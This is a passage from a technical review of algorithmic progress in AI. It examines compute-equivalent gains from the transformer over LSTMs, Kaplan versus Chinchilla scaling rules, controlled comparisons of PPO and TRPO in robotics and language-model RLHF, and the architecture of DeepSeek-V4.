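Gundlach and colleagues contrast the small gain they measured with a 60-fold gain that they wrongly credit to Ho and colleagues, who were quoting the 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown calculated for translation. Ho and colleagues' own statistical estimate was an 8- to 10-fold gain, which is close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured at a loss of 5.3.

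### Why the gain grows with compute

The gain rose from 7.9 to 29 because the two curves have different exponents. To halve its loss above the floor, the LSTM needs 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much compute, while the modern transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18.

In the formula from the first section, C is the old method's budget, here the LSTM's, and the gain is proportional to C^(1 − α/β), where α is the LSTM's exponent and β the transformer's. If C is the transformer's budget instead, the same two curves give a gain of

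(a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1).

The two versions use the same curves but give different numbers. With the exponents for the LSTM and the modern transformer, the gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 when the transformer's compute budget increases tenfold, and by about 1.9 when the LSTM's does. A published gain "at 10^22 FLOP" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether that is the transformer's compute or the LSTM's.

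Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the compute budgets of notable models. They assumed that these budgets grew 4.2-fold a year and reached about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2025, which implies about 2 × 10^18 FLOP in 2017 and 1.1 × 10^22 in 2023. In the revised paper, the gain from the LSTM to the early transformer is about 77 at the 2017 budget and 352 at the 2023 budget.

The gain rose much less than the transformer's fitted curve alone implies. The 2023 budget is about 5,500 times the 2017 budget, and the Retro transformer's exponent implies a 17-fold increase in the gain over that range. The figure of 352 is lower because it is for a transformer trained by the rules that Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020, which wasted compute on large models. The paper counts the correction of those rules as a separate advance.

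### The balance between parameters and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any added compute to enlarge the model. As Gundlach and colleagues state this rule, parameters grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. The Chinchilla paper of 2022 found that the two should grow at about the same rate. Later researchers traced the error to the small models in the 2020 experiments, a parameter count that left some parameters out, and a learning-rate warm-up of the same length at every model size.

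The difference is large at high compute. With 10^23 FLOP and the same architecture, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the best allocation under the Chinchilla formula is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues treat the Chinchilla formula as the truth and calculate how much compute someone who follows Kaplan's rule wastes. Their equation gives these gains:

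| Compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | 10^16 | 10^19 | 10^20 | 10^22 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the Chinchilla balance | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 18 |

At about 10^19 FLOP the two rules agree, so comparing them only at that scale would have given no reason to switch. Above that, Kaplan's rule trains the model on too little text. The part of the loss due to limited data falls only as C^(−0.076), while the loss with the best balance of model size and data falls as C^(−0.154). With these exponents, the compute saving, C^(1 − α/β), eventually grows slightly faster than the square root of compute. Ho and colleagues had estimated the saving at only two to four times for the largest models of their day.

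This change only required altering two numbers in a training plan, and it gave a gain of about 3.5-fold at the 2023 budget. Measured the same way, the switch from LSTMs to the transformer gave a gain about a hundred times larger.

### The total, and what it depends on

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 at the 2023 budget from all the advances they consider, down from 6,930 in the first version of the paper. The revised total is roughly the product of four gains: 352 from the transformer, 3.5 from the balance of parameters and data, 2 from mixture-of-experts layers and 1.33 from the smaller components. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for about 72 per cent of the total. Ho and colleagues calculated 23 per cent, assuming that the transformer's gain hardly changes with scale.

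The total halved between versions, which suggests that it is imprecise. A small change in a fitted slope has little effect within the range of the experiments but greatly changes an extrapolation five orders of magnitude beyond it.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. The algorithms appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The difference arises because LSTMs would make worse use of the extra compute. This suggests that some of what earlier studies counted as a steady stream of new ideas was one idea from 2017, the transformer, becoming more useful as compute grew.

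### The components added since 2017

In the same experiments, Gundlach and colleagues measured the value of later improvements to the transformer. They reverted one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function in the feed-forward network (SwiGLU for GeLU) | 1.17 |
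| Rotary positional encoding in place of sines and cosines added at the start | 1.44 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |
| Normalisation before each component, not after it | 1.87 |
| RMSNorm in place of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Adam optimiser in place of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |

Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their dot product reflects the distance between the two tokens. The paper did not test mixture-of-experts layers, which are hard to train at this size. Its figure for their gain, up to 2x, comes from other studies.

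None of these gains exceeds 2, and they do not multiply. Multiplying the separate gains for the four components that distinguish the modern transformer from the Retro version predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but reverting all four at once lost a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to fitting a Model T engine to a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Removing a component alone overstates its value if it was chosen to suit the others. The same problem affects the step from the LSTM to the transformer, where multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7 but the direct comparison gives 7.9.

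Even a direct comparison leaves some doubt, because the size of the gain depends on how it is measured. The gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from the fitted curves, while individual training runs give 2.7 and 5.9. A gain of less than about 2 is therefore barely larger than the difference between two reasonable ways of measuring it.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, also divide advances into those that help at every scale and those that help mainly at large scale. They place the transformer in the second group and put its gain at 20 to 50. Both ends of that range come from the 2017 translation results rather than their own experiments, and both compare a single transformer with an ensemble, which probably overstates the gain. For the lower end, they give 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP as the training compute of the best older system on English to French, but in the 2017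 paper that figure is for the ConvS2S ensemble on English to German. The ratio of 20 still holds for German, where the base transformer beat that ensemble, but on French the base transformer scored lower than the older systems.

Sanderson and colleagues varied the components of GPT-2 models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and measured the gain as the ratio of the steps two versions needed to reach the same loss.

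| Change | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

In multi-query attention, all heads share one set of keys and values, and in sparse attention, each position attends to only some of the earlier positions. Both techniques made training less efficient in the smaller model and left efficiency roughly unchanged in the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the advances depend on scale.

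The paper classifies layer normalisation and rotary encoding as independent of scale, but their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to show whether the decline would continue.

The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, well below the baseline's 3.54. By the paper's definition, a method that reaches the baseline's final loss within the 50,000 steps has a gain of at least 1, so the reported gain of 0.96 cannot be right if the losses are. The results are better evidence that gains can change with model size than they are for any particular gain figure. The experiment included no LSTM, so it cannot measure the gain from moving from LSTMs to the transformer.

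### The length of the extrapolation

Gundlach and colleagues report very tight fits, with a margin of error of at most 0.001 on each exponent. That margin accounts only for the scatter of the points around the fitted line. Varying the assumed floor between 1.6 and 2.2 made little difference to the total.

The total gain is far more sensitive to the slopes. When the paper varies the gap between the exponents of the LSTM and the transformer by 25 per cent in either direction and keeps the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. When it keeps the coefficients fixed instead, the gain ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but this second test is too pessimistic because it also changes the losses at scales where the experiments had measured them.

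Even the first range assumes that the curves stay straight. The largest LSTM was trained on 40 tokens per parameter and used about 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. A gain of 352 at a transformer budget of 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP means that an LSTM would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to match the transformer, or 40 million times as much as the largest LSTM used. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho objected to the first version because the gap between the slopes might change with scale, in which case a gap measured on tiny models would be a poor guide to large ones.

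Earlier evidence on whether algorithms change the slope is mixed. As Gundlach and colleagues recount, Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that two kinds of recurrent network improved with data at the same rate, as did models trained with two different optimisers. In 2022 Bansal and colleagues found little difference in translation between pure transformers and mixtures of transformer and LSTM. Much of the theory also ties the exponent to the data rather than the network. However, in 2021 Droppo and Elibol found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in modelling speech. Because this result is for speech, it supports the direction of the effect but does not help estimate its size for text.

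### The choice of LSTM

The LSTM in these experiments was also a weak representative of recurrent networks. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate as carefully as the transformer's but took most other settings from a model of one size. They also backpropagated gradients through only 32 tokens at a time, so the LSTM got no direct training signal about relationships between tokens further apart than that. The transformer learned from all 128 tokens of each sequence at once.

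The LSTM was also very shallow. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, most of the parameters in a small language model are in the table that stores a vector for each token. In the largest LSTM, which was 384 numbers wide, this table has 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, and the recurrent layer has only about 1.2 million. In the largest transformer, the table has about 13 million of 29 million parameters, and the remaining 16 million are spread over 16 layers. Making the LSTM larger mostly meant giving it longer token vectors, so it is unsurprising that its loss fell slowly.

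Gundlach and colleagues found that one LSTM layer beat two, and earlier studies had also recommended shallow LSTMs at this size, but these were all plain LSTMs. RNMT+ stacked up to eight LSTM layers with layer normalisation and residual connections, and Chen and colleagues found that training was unstable without the normalisation. If the plain LSTM could not use depth because it lacked techniques that any transformer has, Gundlach and colleagues' experiment repeats the problem that Chen and colleagues set out to remove.

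The two studies overlap enough in scale to show how much this might matter. Training the big transformer on German took roughly 10^19 FLOP, assuming a training step takes three times the arithmetic of a forward pass. At that budget, the fitted curves for the LSTM and the Retro transformer imply a gain of about 140-fold. But Chen and colleagues trained a recurrent network at that scale, and it beat the transformer with slightly fewer FLOP.

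The translation comparison does not refute the figure of 140, because translation involves short sentences and a decoder that can attend to the whole source text. A language model has no source text to attend to and must keep everything it needs in its memory, where recurrence should be weakest. However, the experiments used 128-token sequences, and Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs fall behind mainly after the first 100 tokens. The experiments therefore left out most of the range in which the transformer does best, and a test on longer texts might have shown a larger gain.

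Testing newer recurrent networks could show whether the gap comes from recurrence or from the old LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues left out all variants developed after 2018, including the xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM. Their question was historical, so a 2017 LSTM is the right baseline, but without newer networks their result cannot show that recurrence itself scales badly.

In 2025, Danieli and colleagues trained LSTM-style models with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. Training a transformer that large on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. At that scale, the fitted curves imply that the plain LSTM would need at least a thousand times as much compute to match it. Danieli and colleagues could draw on eight more years of research, including a method for training nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel. Their models match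 the transformer at one size, so the result doesn't directly measure the slope of their scaling curve. But if a recurrent network can close a thousandfold gap, much of that gap must have come from other features of the 2017 LSTM and the way people trained it.

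## Controlled experiments on PPO

In OpenAI's 2017 tests, PPO beat most of the other algorithms when each had the same number of interactions with the environment. When later researchers gave TRPO the same implementation details as PPO, TRPO roughly matched PPO in one study and mostly beat it in another. None of these studies measured a compute-equivalent gain.

### The tests of 2017

Schulman and colleagues first compared ways to limit how much each update changes the policy. They trained each version three times on each of seven simulated robot tasks, such as hopping and walking, for one million steps per run. The three runs used different random seeds, which set the network's starting parameters and the random choices during training. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1, then averaged each version's 21 runs.

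| Objective | Settings | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Every version with clipping or a penalty did far better than the version with neither, whose average score is negative because it did much worse than a random policy on one task, HalfCheetah. The evidence that clipping is better than a penalty is weaker. Clipping's best score, at ε = 0.2, is 0.08 above that of the best adaptive penalty, but raising ε to 0.3 lowers the score by 0.12, which puts it below several of the penalties.

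Next, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with TRPO, two forms of A2C, a plain policy gradient method with an adaptive step size, and the cross-entropy method, an older random search technique. PPO did best on almost all seven tasks. The other methods had tuned settings too, but PPO had a small advantage because they had chosen its ε on the same tasks.

The last experiment compared PPO with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games, with three runs per game and 10 million steps per run. ACER stores old experience and trains on it again.

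| Games won, by measure | PPO | ACER | A2C | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

PPO won more games on the first measure, which favors fast learning, and ACER won more on the second, which favors final skill. The paper describes PPO as similar to ACER in sample efficiency but much simpler. The win counts don't show the margins, which were large in some games. PPO finished with 9,929 points on Kangaroo to ACER's 50, while ACER finished with 156,226 on Video Pinball to PPO's 37,389.

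### What three seeds can support

Three runs provide little evidence about performance on a single task. Engstrom and colleagues later trained at least 80 agents per algorithm on the walking task Walker2d, where PPO averaged 3,292 points and TRPO 2,791. If each average came from 80 agents, the margins of error imply that single runs had a standard deviation of about 610 points for PPO and 370 for TRPO. With only three runs of each, TRPO would have the higher average score about 11 per cent of the time, despite being 500 points worse in the larger experiment.

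Combining results from many tasks makes it easier to tell real differences from luck. On the final Atari scores, PPO beat A2C on 40 games and lost on 8, which luck cannot plausibly explain. The results against ACER are less certain. If PPO and ACER were equally likely to win each game, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would happen about one time in nine, and one at least as uneven as 28 to 19 about one time in four.

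Schulman and colleagues gave no margins of error for their comparison of objectives, so clipping's lead of 0.08 could be due to chance. The score of −0.39 shows that training without a limit can fail badly, but it depends too heavily on one task to show how often this happens.

### Nine details in the code

When Engstrom and colleagues examined OpenAI's standard PPO program, they found nine techniques that the PPO paper described barely or not at all. They called these code-level optimizations:

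- Value clipping limits how far the value network's predictions can move from their previous values.
- Reward scaling divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards.
- Orthogonal initialization sets the starting weights in a particular pattern and scales them differently in each layer.
- Learning-rate annealing shrinks the optimiser's steps as training goes on.
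- Reward clipping cuts off rewards outside a range such as −10 to 10.
- Observation normalisation rescales the network's inputs to mean 0 and variance 1.
- Observation clipping cuts off extreme inputs.
- Tanh activations squeeze the numbers between layers into the range from −1 to 1.
- Gradient clipping shortens the gradient if its total length exceeds 0.5.

None of the nine depends on PPO's objective, and almost any policy gradient method could use them. The PPO paper does mention the tanh activations, which came from earlier work including the TRPO paper, so they probably gave PPO no advantage over TRPO.

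Nine techniques have 512 possible combinations, too many for Engstrom and colleagues to test, so they tested all 16 combinations of the first four on Walker2d and Humanoid, a simulated human body. For each combination, they tried a range of learning rates with five seeds and kept the best rate. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each made a large difference, and PPO reached the highest rewards in the experiment only with all three.

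They then separated the effect of the code-level optimizations from that of the algorithm. PPO-minimal is PPO without these optimizations, and TRPO+ is TRPO with them. The table gives average rewards with 95 per cent intervals.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,292 (3,157–3,426) | 2,513 (2,391–2,632) | 806 (785–827) |
| PPO-minimal | 2,735 (2,602–2,866) | 2,142 (2,008–2,279) | 674 (656–695) |
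| TRPO | 2,791 (2,709–2,873) | 2,043 (1,948–2,136) | 586 (576–596) |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 (2,976–3,126) | 2,466 (2,381–2,549) | 1,030 (979–1,083) |

Standard PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the details, PPO trails TRPO by 56 points on Walker2d and leads by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. The details therefore account for the whole lead on Walker2d, about 79 per cent of it on Hopper and 60 per cent on Humanoid. When TRPO also has the details (TRPO+), PPO leads on Walker2d, the two are about level on Hopper, and TRPO+ is well ahead on Humanoid.

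Engstrom and colleagues conclude that these details explain most of PPO's lead over TRPO and matter more than the choice between the two algorithms. The largest gain from adding them was between 421 and 557 points, depending on the task, while the largest change from switching algorithms was between 99 and 242 points.

The first conclusion holds up well, but the second is less secure on Humanoid. There the details added 444 points to TRPO but only 132 to PPO. TRPO+ outscored PPO by 224 points, more than the details added to PPO, so the choice of algorithm did matter on that task, though it favored TRPO. TRPO+ may also have benefited from a wider search for good settings. Engstrom and colleagues searched over the details for TRPO+ and let its KL limit change during training, whereas PPO used the details unchanged from OpenAI's program.

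### PPO without clipping

The same study tested PPO with the code-level optimizations but no clipping. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. Clipping clearly helped on Walker2d, where standard PPO scored 425 points more, but the two versions' margins of error overlap on the other two tasks.

A difference in learning rates probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the −0.39 that Schulman and colleagues measured without clipping. Their 2017 experiments used the same rate, 0.0003, for every version. Engstrom and colleagues searched for a suitable rate and chose values between 0.00002 and 0.00007 for PPO without clipping, about five to eight times lower than for PPO with it. They also searched over the other details for the version without clipping. With small enough steps, the policy may stay close to the old one even without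 clipping. Clipping would then be useful mainly because it allows larger steps and makes the learning rate easier to choose.

### TRPO ahead of PPO

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (Tomar, Shani et al., 2020) compared PPO and TRPO over much longer runs of 10 million steps. It tested minimal versions of both algorithms and versions with five code-level optimizations and generalized advantage estimation. The scores are averages of five runs.

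| Task | TRPO, minimal | PPO, minimal | TRPO, enhanced | PPO, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,382 | 1,281 | 1,979 | 2,051 |
| Walker2d | 2,454 | 424 | 4,473 | 1,490 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,726 | 617 | 3,751 | 2,041 |
| Ant | 1,716 | −40 | 4,682 | 59 |
| Humanoid | 449 | 448 | 4,414 | 529 |
| HumanoidStandup | 100,408 | 96,068 | 149,847 | 97,223 |

Tomar and colleagues conclude that TRPO consistently outperforms PPO. TRPO is ahead, often by a factor of two or more, except on minimal Humanoid, where the two tie, and enhanced Hopper, where PPO has a small lead.

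Part of the gap comes from PPO getting worse during long runs. On some tasks its score rose for about the first million steps and then fell. On Ant, a four-legged robot, both algorithms scored about 1,000 points at one million steps, but TRPO then rose to 4,682 while PPO dropped to 59. The tests of 2017 stopped at one million steps, too early to show this decline.

The hyperparameters may also have lowered PPO's scores. Tomar and colleagues used those of the 2017 paper, which Schulman and colleagues chose for runs of one million steps. Engstrom and colleagues instead searched for good settings on each task, and their PPO scored 3,292 on Walker2d, more than twice the score of the enhanced PPO in Tomar and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is therefore better evidence that PPO's usual settings are unreliable in long runs than that PPO could never match TRPO.

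The study's main purpose was to introduce another algorithm, MDPO, which replaces clipping with a KL penalty. It takes several gradient steps on the whole batch and strengthens the penalty as training goes on. The enhanced version beat PPO on all six tasks and TRPO on five, so good results require neither TRPO's strict limit nor clipping. MDPO is also close to the penalty version of PPO, which had done worse than clipping in 2017. Tomar and colleagues suspect that the small minibatches and the method of adjusting the penalty hurt the older version. They had a stake in the result, since MDPO was their own algorithm.

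### A study that favors PPO's objective

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google ran a much larger experiment in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They wrote a single program with more than 50 options and trained over 250,000 agents on five of the same robot tasks. They divided the options into groups and tried random combinations within one group at a time, keeping everything else at settings that worked well. For each option, they reported roughly the expected score of the best of 20 random combinations of the others.

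One group compared PPO's clipped objective with a plain policy gradient and several newer objectives. PPO's objective performed best on four of the five tasks and close to the best on HalfCheetah. With each objective at its best settings, PPO's still led on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks. Neither task was in PPO's original seven-task comparison, so nobody had tuned PPO's standard settings for them.

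The plain policy gradient did worse on every task. Andrychowicz and colleagues think this is because it has no protection against data that becomes stale during several passes through a batch. They found that making several passes was crucial for learning from few interactions. The plain policy gradient's worse performance supports the original argument for limiting how much the policy changes. Adding a KL penalty or limit to PPO's objective helped only on HalfCheetah, perhaps because clipping already limited the policy enough.

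The study also confirmed that some details matter a great deal. Shrinking the initial weights of the policy's last layer raised the score on Humanoid by 66 per cent. Observation normalisation was crucial on every task except Hopper. Gradient clipping helped only slightly, and annealing the learning rate made little difference except on Ant, where it added 15 per cent. Value clipping made the results worse, although it is part of OpenAI's PPO program.

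The favorable result for PPO does not contradict the other two studies, because TRPO was not among the alternatives tested. The study shows that PPO has a good objective for several passes over the same data, but not whether PPO beats TRPO. The runs were also short, at one or two million steps, and scores were averaged over training, which favors fast learning and gives little weight to a late decline. PPO had done well by the same kind of measure on Atari. The fixed settings were close to the defaults of OpenAI's PPO program, so objectives that they did not suit may have scored lower than they could have. Andrychowicz and colleagues say that they did not intend the test as a general ranking of the objectives.

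### Clipping in language models

Training on robot tasks starts with a random policy, but reinforcement learning for language models starts with a model that already writes well. Each token is an action, and the reward usually arrives only when the text is complete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, that reward comes from a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of texts.

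Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether PPO's main parts are useful in this setting. They trained two models, Pythia and Llama, each with about 7 billion parameters, to write summaries or helpful and harmless replies. Removing clipping from the policy and the value network had no meaningful effect on the reward. On average, less than 5 per cent of the loss was clipped in a batch, so the policy was already changing slowly. Also removing the probability ratio did no harm.

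The experiments also varied λ, the generalized advantage estimation parameter. The reward was highest at λ = 1, where the value network supplies only a baseline, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Here, relying more on predicted values added bias that hurt the reward more than the reduction in noise helped it.

RLOO, a simpler method, needs no value network. It generates several texts for the same prompt and compares each text's reward with the average reward of the others. If four texts receive rewards of 3, 1, 2 and 2, the first has an advantage of 3 − (1 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.33. REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992, can also work without a value network, by subtracting the average of all rewards so far in training from each text's reward. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged each method's text better than a reference text.

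| Method | Value network | Summaries, Pythia | Replies, Pythia | Replies, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Plain policy gradient, λ = 1 | yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with average reward | no | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two texts per prompt | no | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four texts per prompt | no | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

All the simpler methods beat PPO. Those without a value network also use less memory than PPO, which has to load up to four large models at once: the policy, the value network, the reward model and a copy of the starting model. RLOO uses some of the saved memory to generate more texts.

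The size of PPO's deficit is less certain. On Llama, PPO's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the plain policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four texts. Poor settings may have made PPO's replies so short, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not check GPT-4's preferences against people's.

A later experiment suggests that clipping does matter for stability. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a variant of PPO without a value network, to train a model with 3 billion parameters on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. The gradient of PPO's objective uses the probability ratio both to decide which actions to clip and to weight the rest. Training stayed about as stable without the weighting but became unstable without the clipping. Two other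 variants showed the same pattern. A third, which makes smaller updates, stayed stable without clipping for the 300 training steps of the test.

They also tried making only one update per batch, so clipping never acted, and GRPO eventually collapsed. This collapse came later, so they ran those tests for 800 steps to see it. The variant that seemed stable after 300 steps might therefore have failed in a longer run.

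One likely reason for the disagreement is the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Ahmadian and colleagues included this penalty in the reward, while Zhang and colleagues left it out of their main tests because models often need to move far from their starting point to learn difficult reasoning. In their tests, another method that uses neither clipping nor the ratio also collapsed until they added a strong enough penalty, but a small penalty did not prevent the collapse of GRPO with one update per batch. Clipping therefore seems to matter less when something else limits how much the policy changes, which is consistent with the success of the low learning rates on robot tasks.

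Zhang and colleagues also replaced clipping with a simpler rule that needs no old probabilities. For a small change δ in the probability p of one outcome, they show that the KL divergence is at least about

δ²/(2p(1 − p)).

The same change therefore moves the policy about 13 times as far, measured by KL divergence, at p = 0.98 as at p = 0.5. Their rule ignores texts to which the model already gives an average probability per token above about 0.86. It performed about as well as GRPO on Countdown and mathematics problems and stayed stable with one update per batch. It also cut training time by about 18 per cent on average compared with a standard program that recalculates the old probabilities.

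### The value network in language models

The case against the value network is also less clear than the results for RLOO suggest. *GRPO-λ* (2025) notes that PPO's value network is useful only if it is reasonably accurate, and that learning accurate values is hard when the only reward is a yes or no at the end of a long text. But *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes the instability of value networks in long reasoning tasks to how researchers train them. In its experiments, the instability decreased when each policy update was small and had low variance.

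*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from other kinds of reinforcement learning that comparisons within a group of attempts generally cannot replace a value network. When an agent receives rewards throughout a long episode, training has to identify which actions earned them, and an average over whole episodes helps little with that. PPO's value network may therefore be unnecessary for short replies with a single reward but still useful for robots and games.

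### Does PPO save compute?

None of these papers gives a compute-equivalent gain for PPO over TRPO or A2C. They mostly compare scores after a fixed number of interactions, and the computation per interaction differs between algorithms.

Suppose that running the network forward on one step takes one unit of computation and training on it takes three. A2C trains on each step once, so it uses 4 units per step. PPO with the Atari settings makes three passes through each batch and uses 10, so it saves network computation only if it reaches the same score in less than 40 per cent of the interactions A2C needs. With ten passes, as on the robot tasks, PPO uses 31 units and the threshold falls to about 13 per cent. A slow simulator raises the threshold. If simulating each step takes another 20 units, A2C uses 24 units and PPO with three passes uses 30, so PPO saves computation if it needs less than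 80 per cent of the interactions. The published Atari win counts and final scores do not show whether PPO was below these thresholds.

It is doubtful that PPO saves FLOP over TRPO. With Engstrom and colleagues' settings on Walker2d, PPO does about 1.3 to 1.6 times as much network arithmetic per batch as TRPO, including the value network. It scored higher than plain TRPO but had no consistent lead over TRPO+ to offset the extra arithmetic. In Tomar and colleagues' test on Ant, PPO and TRPO needed about the same number of interactions to reach 1,000 points. PPO never came close to TRPO's final score, so the compute-equivalent gain at that score is undefined for those settings.

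PPO could still save time. Schulman and colleagues say that it balances sample efficiency, simplicity and running time well, but their 2017 paper reports no running times. Tomar and colleagues say that simple gradient steps are more practical because TRPO's line search fits poorly into automatic differentiation software. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that running more simulators in parallel usually shortened training, given enough processors, but on some tasks it sharply lowered PPO's score after the same number of interactions.

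Tuning also takes compute. If one algorithm needs 20 trial runs to find good settings and another needs two, the second uses far less compute overall, even if their final runs differ only modestly. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that PPO's objective did well when they drew its settings at random, which suggests that it tolerates imperfect choices better than the alternatives they tested. But when they varied all the options at once, the agents learned little or nothing, and Ahmadian and colleagues say that tuning PPO for language models takes specialist knowledge.

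## What later systems kept and replaced

Developers' choices in later systems are another kind of evidence, because the developers had to pay for the results. By 2026, developers of open-weight language models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had changed most parts of the 2017 transformer, but the leading models all kept some form of attention. Developers have kept less of PPO in language models. Widely used successors have no value network, and some also replace the clipped objective.

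### The 2017 design and a 2026 model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, states that both retain the transformer architecture. The table compares the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the 2017 base transformer.

| Part | Base transformer, 2017 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 in the encoder, 6 in the decoder | 61 in one stack |
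| Length of a token's vector | 512 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 8 | 128 |
| Word order | sines and cosines added at the start | rotary encoding inside attention |
| Normalisation | layer normalisation | RMSNorm |
| Feed-forward part | one network, 2,048 wide | 385 networks, each 3,072 wide, with 7 active per token |
| Residual connection | one stream | four streams, mixed at each layer |
| Attention | to every permitted position | to compressed and selected positions |
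| Optimiser | Adam | Muon for most parameters |

The 385 feed-forward networks are a mixture of experts, an idea that Google had already tried in a recurrent translator. One expert processes every token, and a router picks six of the other 384 for each token. The model therefore uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3 per cent, per token.

A learned matrix mixes information among the four residual streams between layers. DeepSeek found that an unrestricted matrix often made training unstable in models with many layers. DeepSeek therefore requires the matrix's entries to be nonnegative and every row and column to sum to 1, which stops the mixing from amplifying the signal.

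The basic arrangement is still that of 2017. Each layer applies masked softmax attention, with queries, keys and values, and then a feed-forward step.

This arrangement has also remained in use as training runs have grown. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that is about 10^25 FLOP, roughly a million times the same estimate for the big transformer of 2017.

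### Attention over a million tokens

DeepSeek changed attention mainly to reduce the computation and memory needed to process and generate long texts. While a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recalculating them. A common configuration stores eight sets of keys and values per token in each layer, with 128 numbers in each key or value and two bytes per number, for a total of 4,096 bytes. With 61 layers and a million tokens, the cache would take about 250 gigabytes.

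DeepSeek-V4 mostly alternates between two kinds of attention layer that need less computation than full attention. One kind merges the keys and values of every four tokens into a single entry. A small scoring network, the indexer, selects the most relevant entries for each query (1,024 of them in V4-Pro), and the layer applies ordinary attention to those entries. The other kind merges every 128 tokens and attends to all the merged entries. Both kinds also attend to the last 128 tokens without compression.

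At a million tokens, a query in the first kind of layer can choose from 250,000 entries but reads only 1,152 vectors, including those for the recent tokens. A query in the second kind reads about 7,900. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller model, V4-Flash, has 21 layers of the first kind, 20 of the second, and two that attend only to recent tokens.

DeepSeek estimates that the resulting cache is about 2 per cent of the size of the common configuration's. At this length, V4-Pro needs 10 per cent of the cache and 27 per cent of the computation per generated token that the company's previous model needed, although the second figure gives low-precision operations less weight. The indexer still scores every compressed entry for every query, so the total work grows quadratically with length, but with a much smaller constant.

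Developers can add this kind of selection to a finished model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek added its indexer by continuing to train an earlier model and changed nothing else in the architecture.

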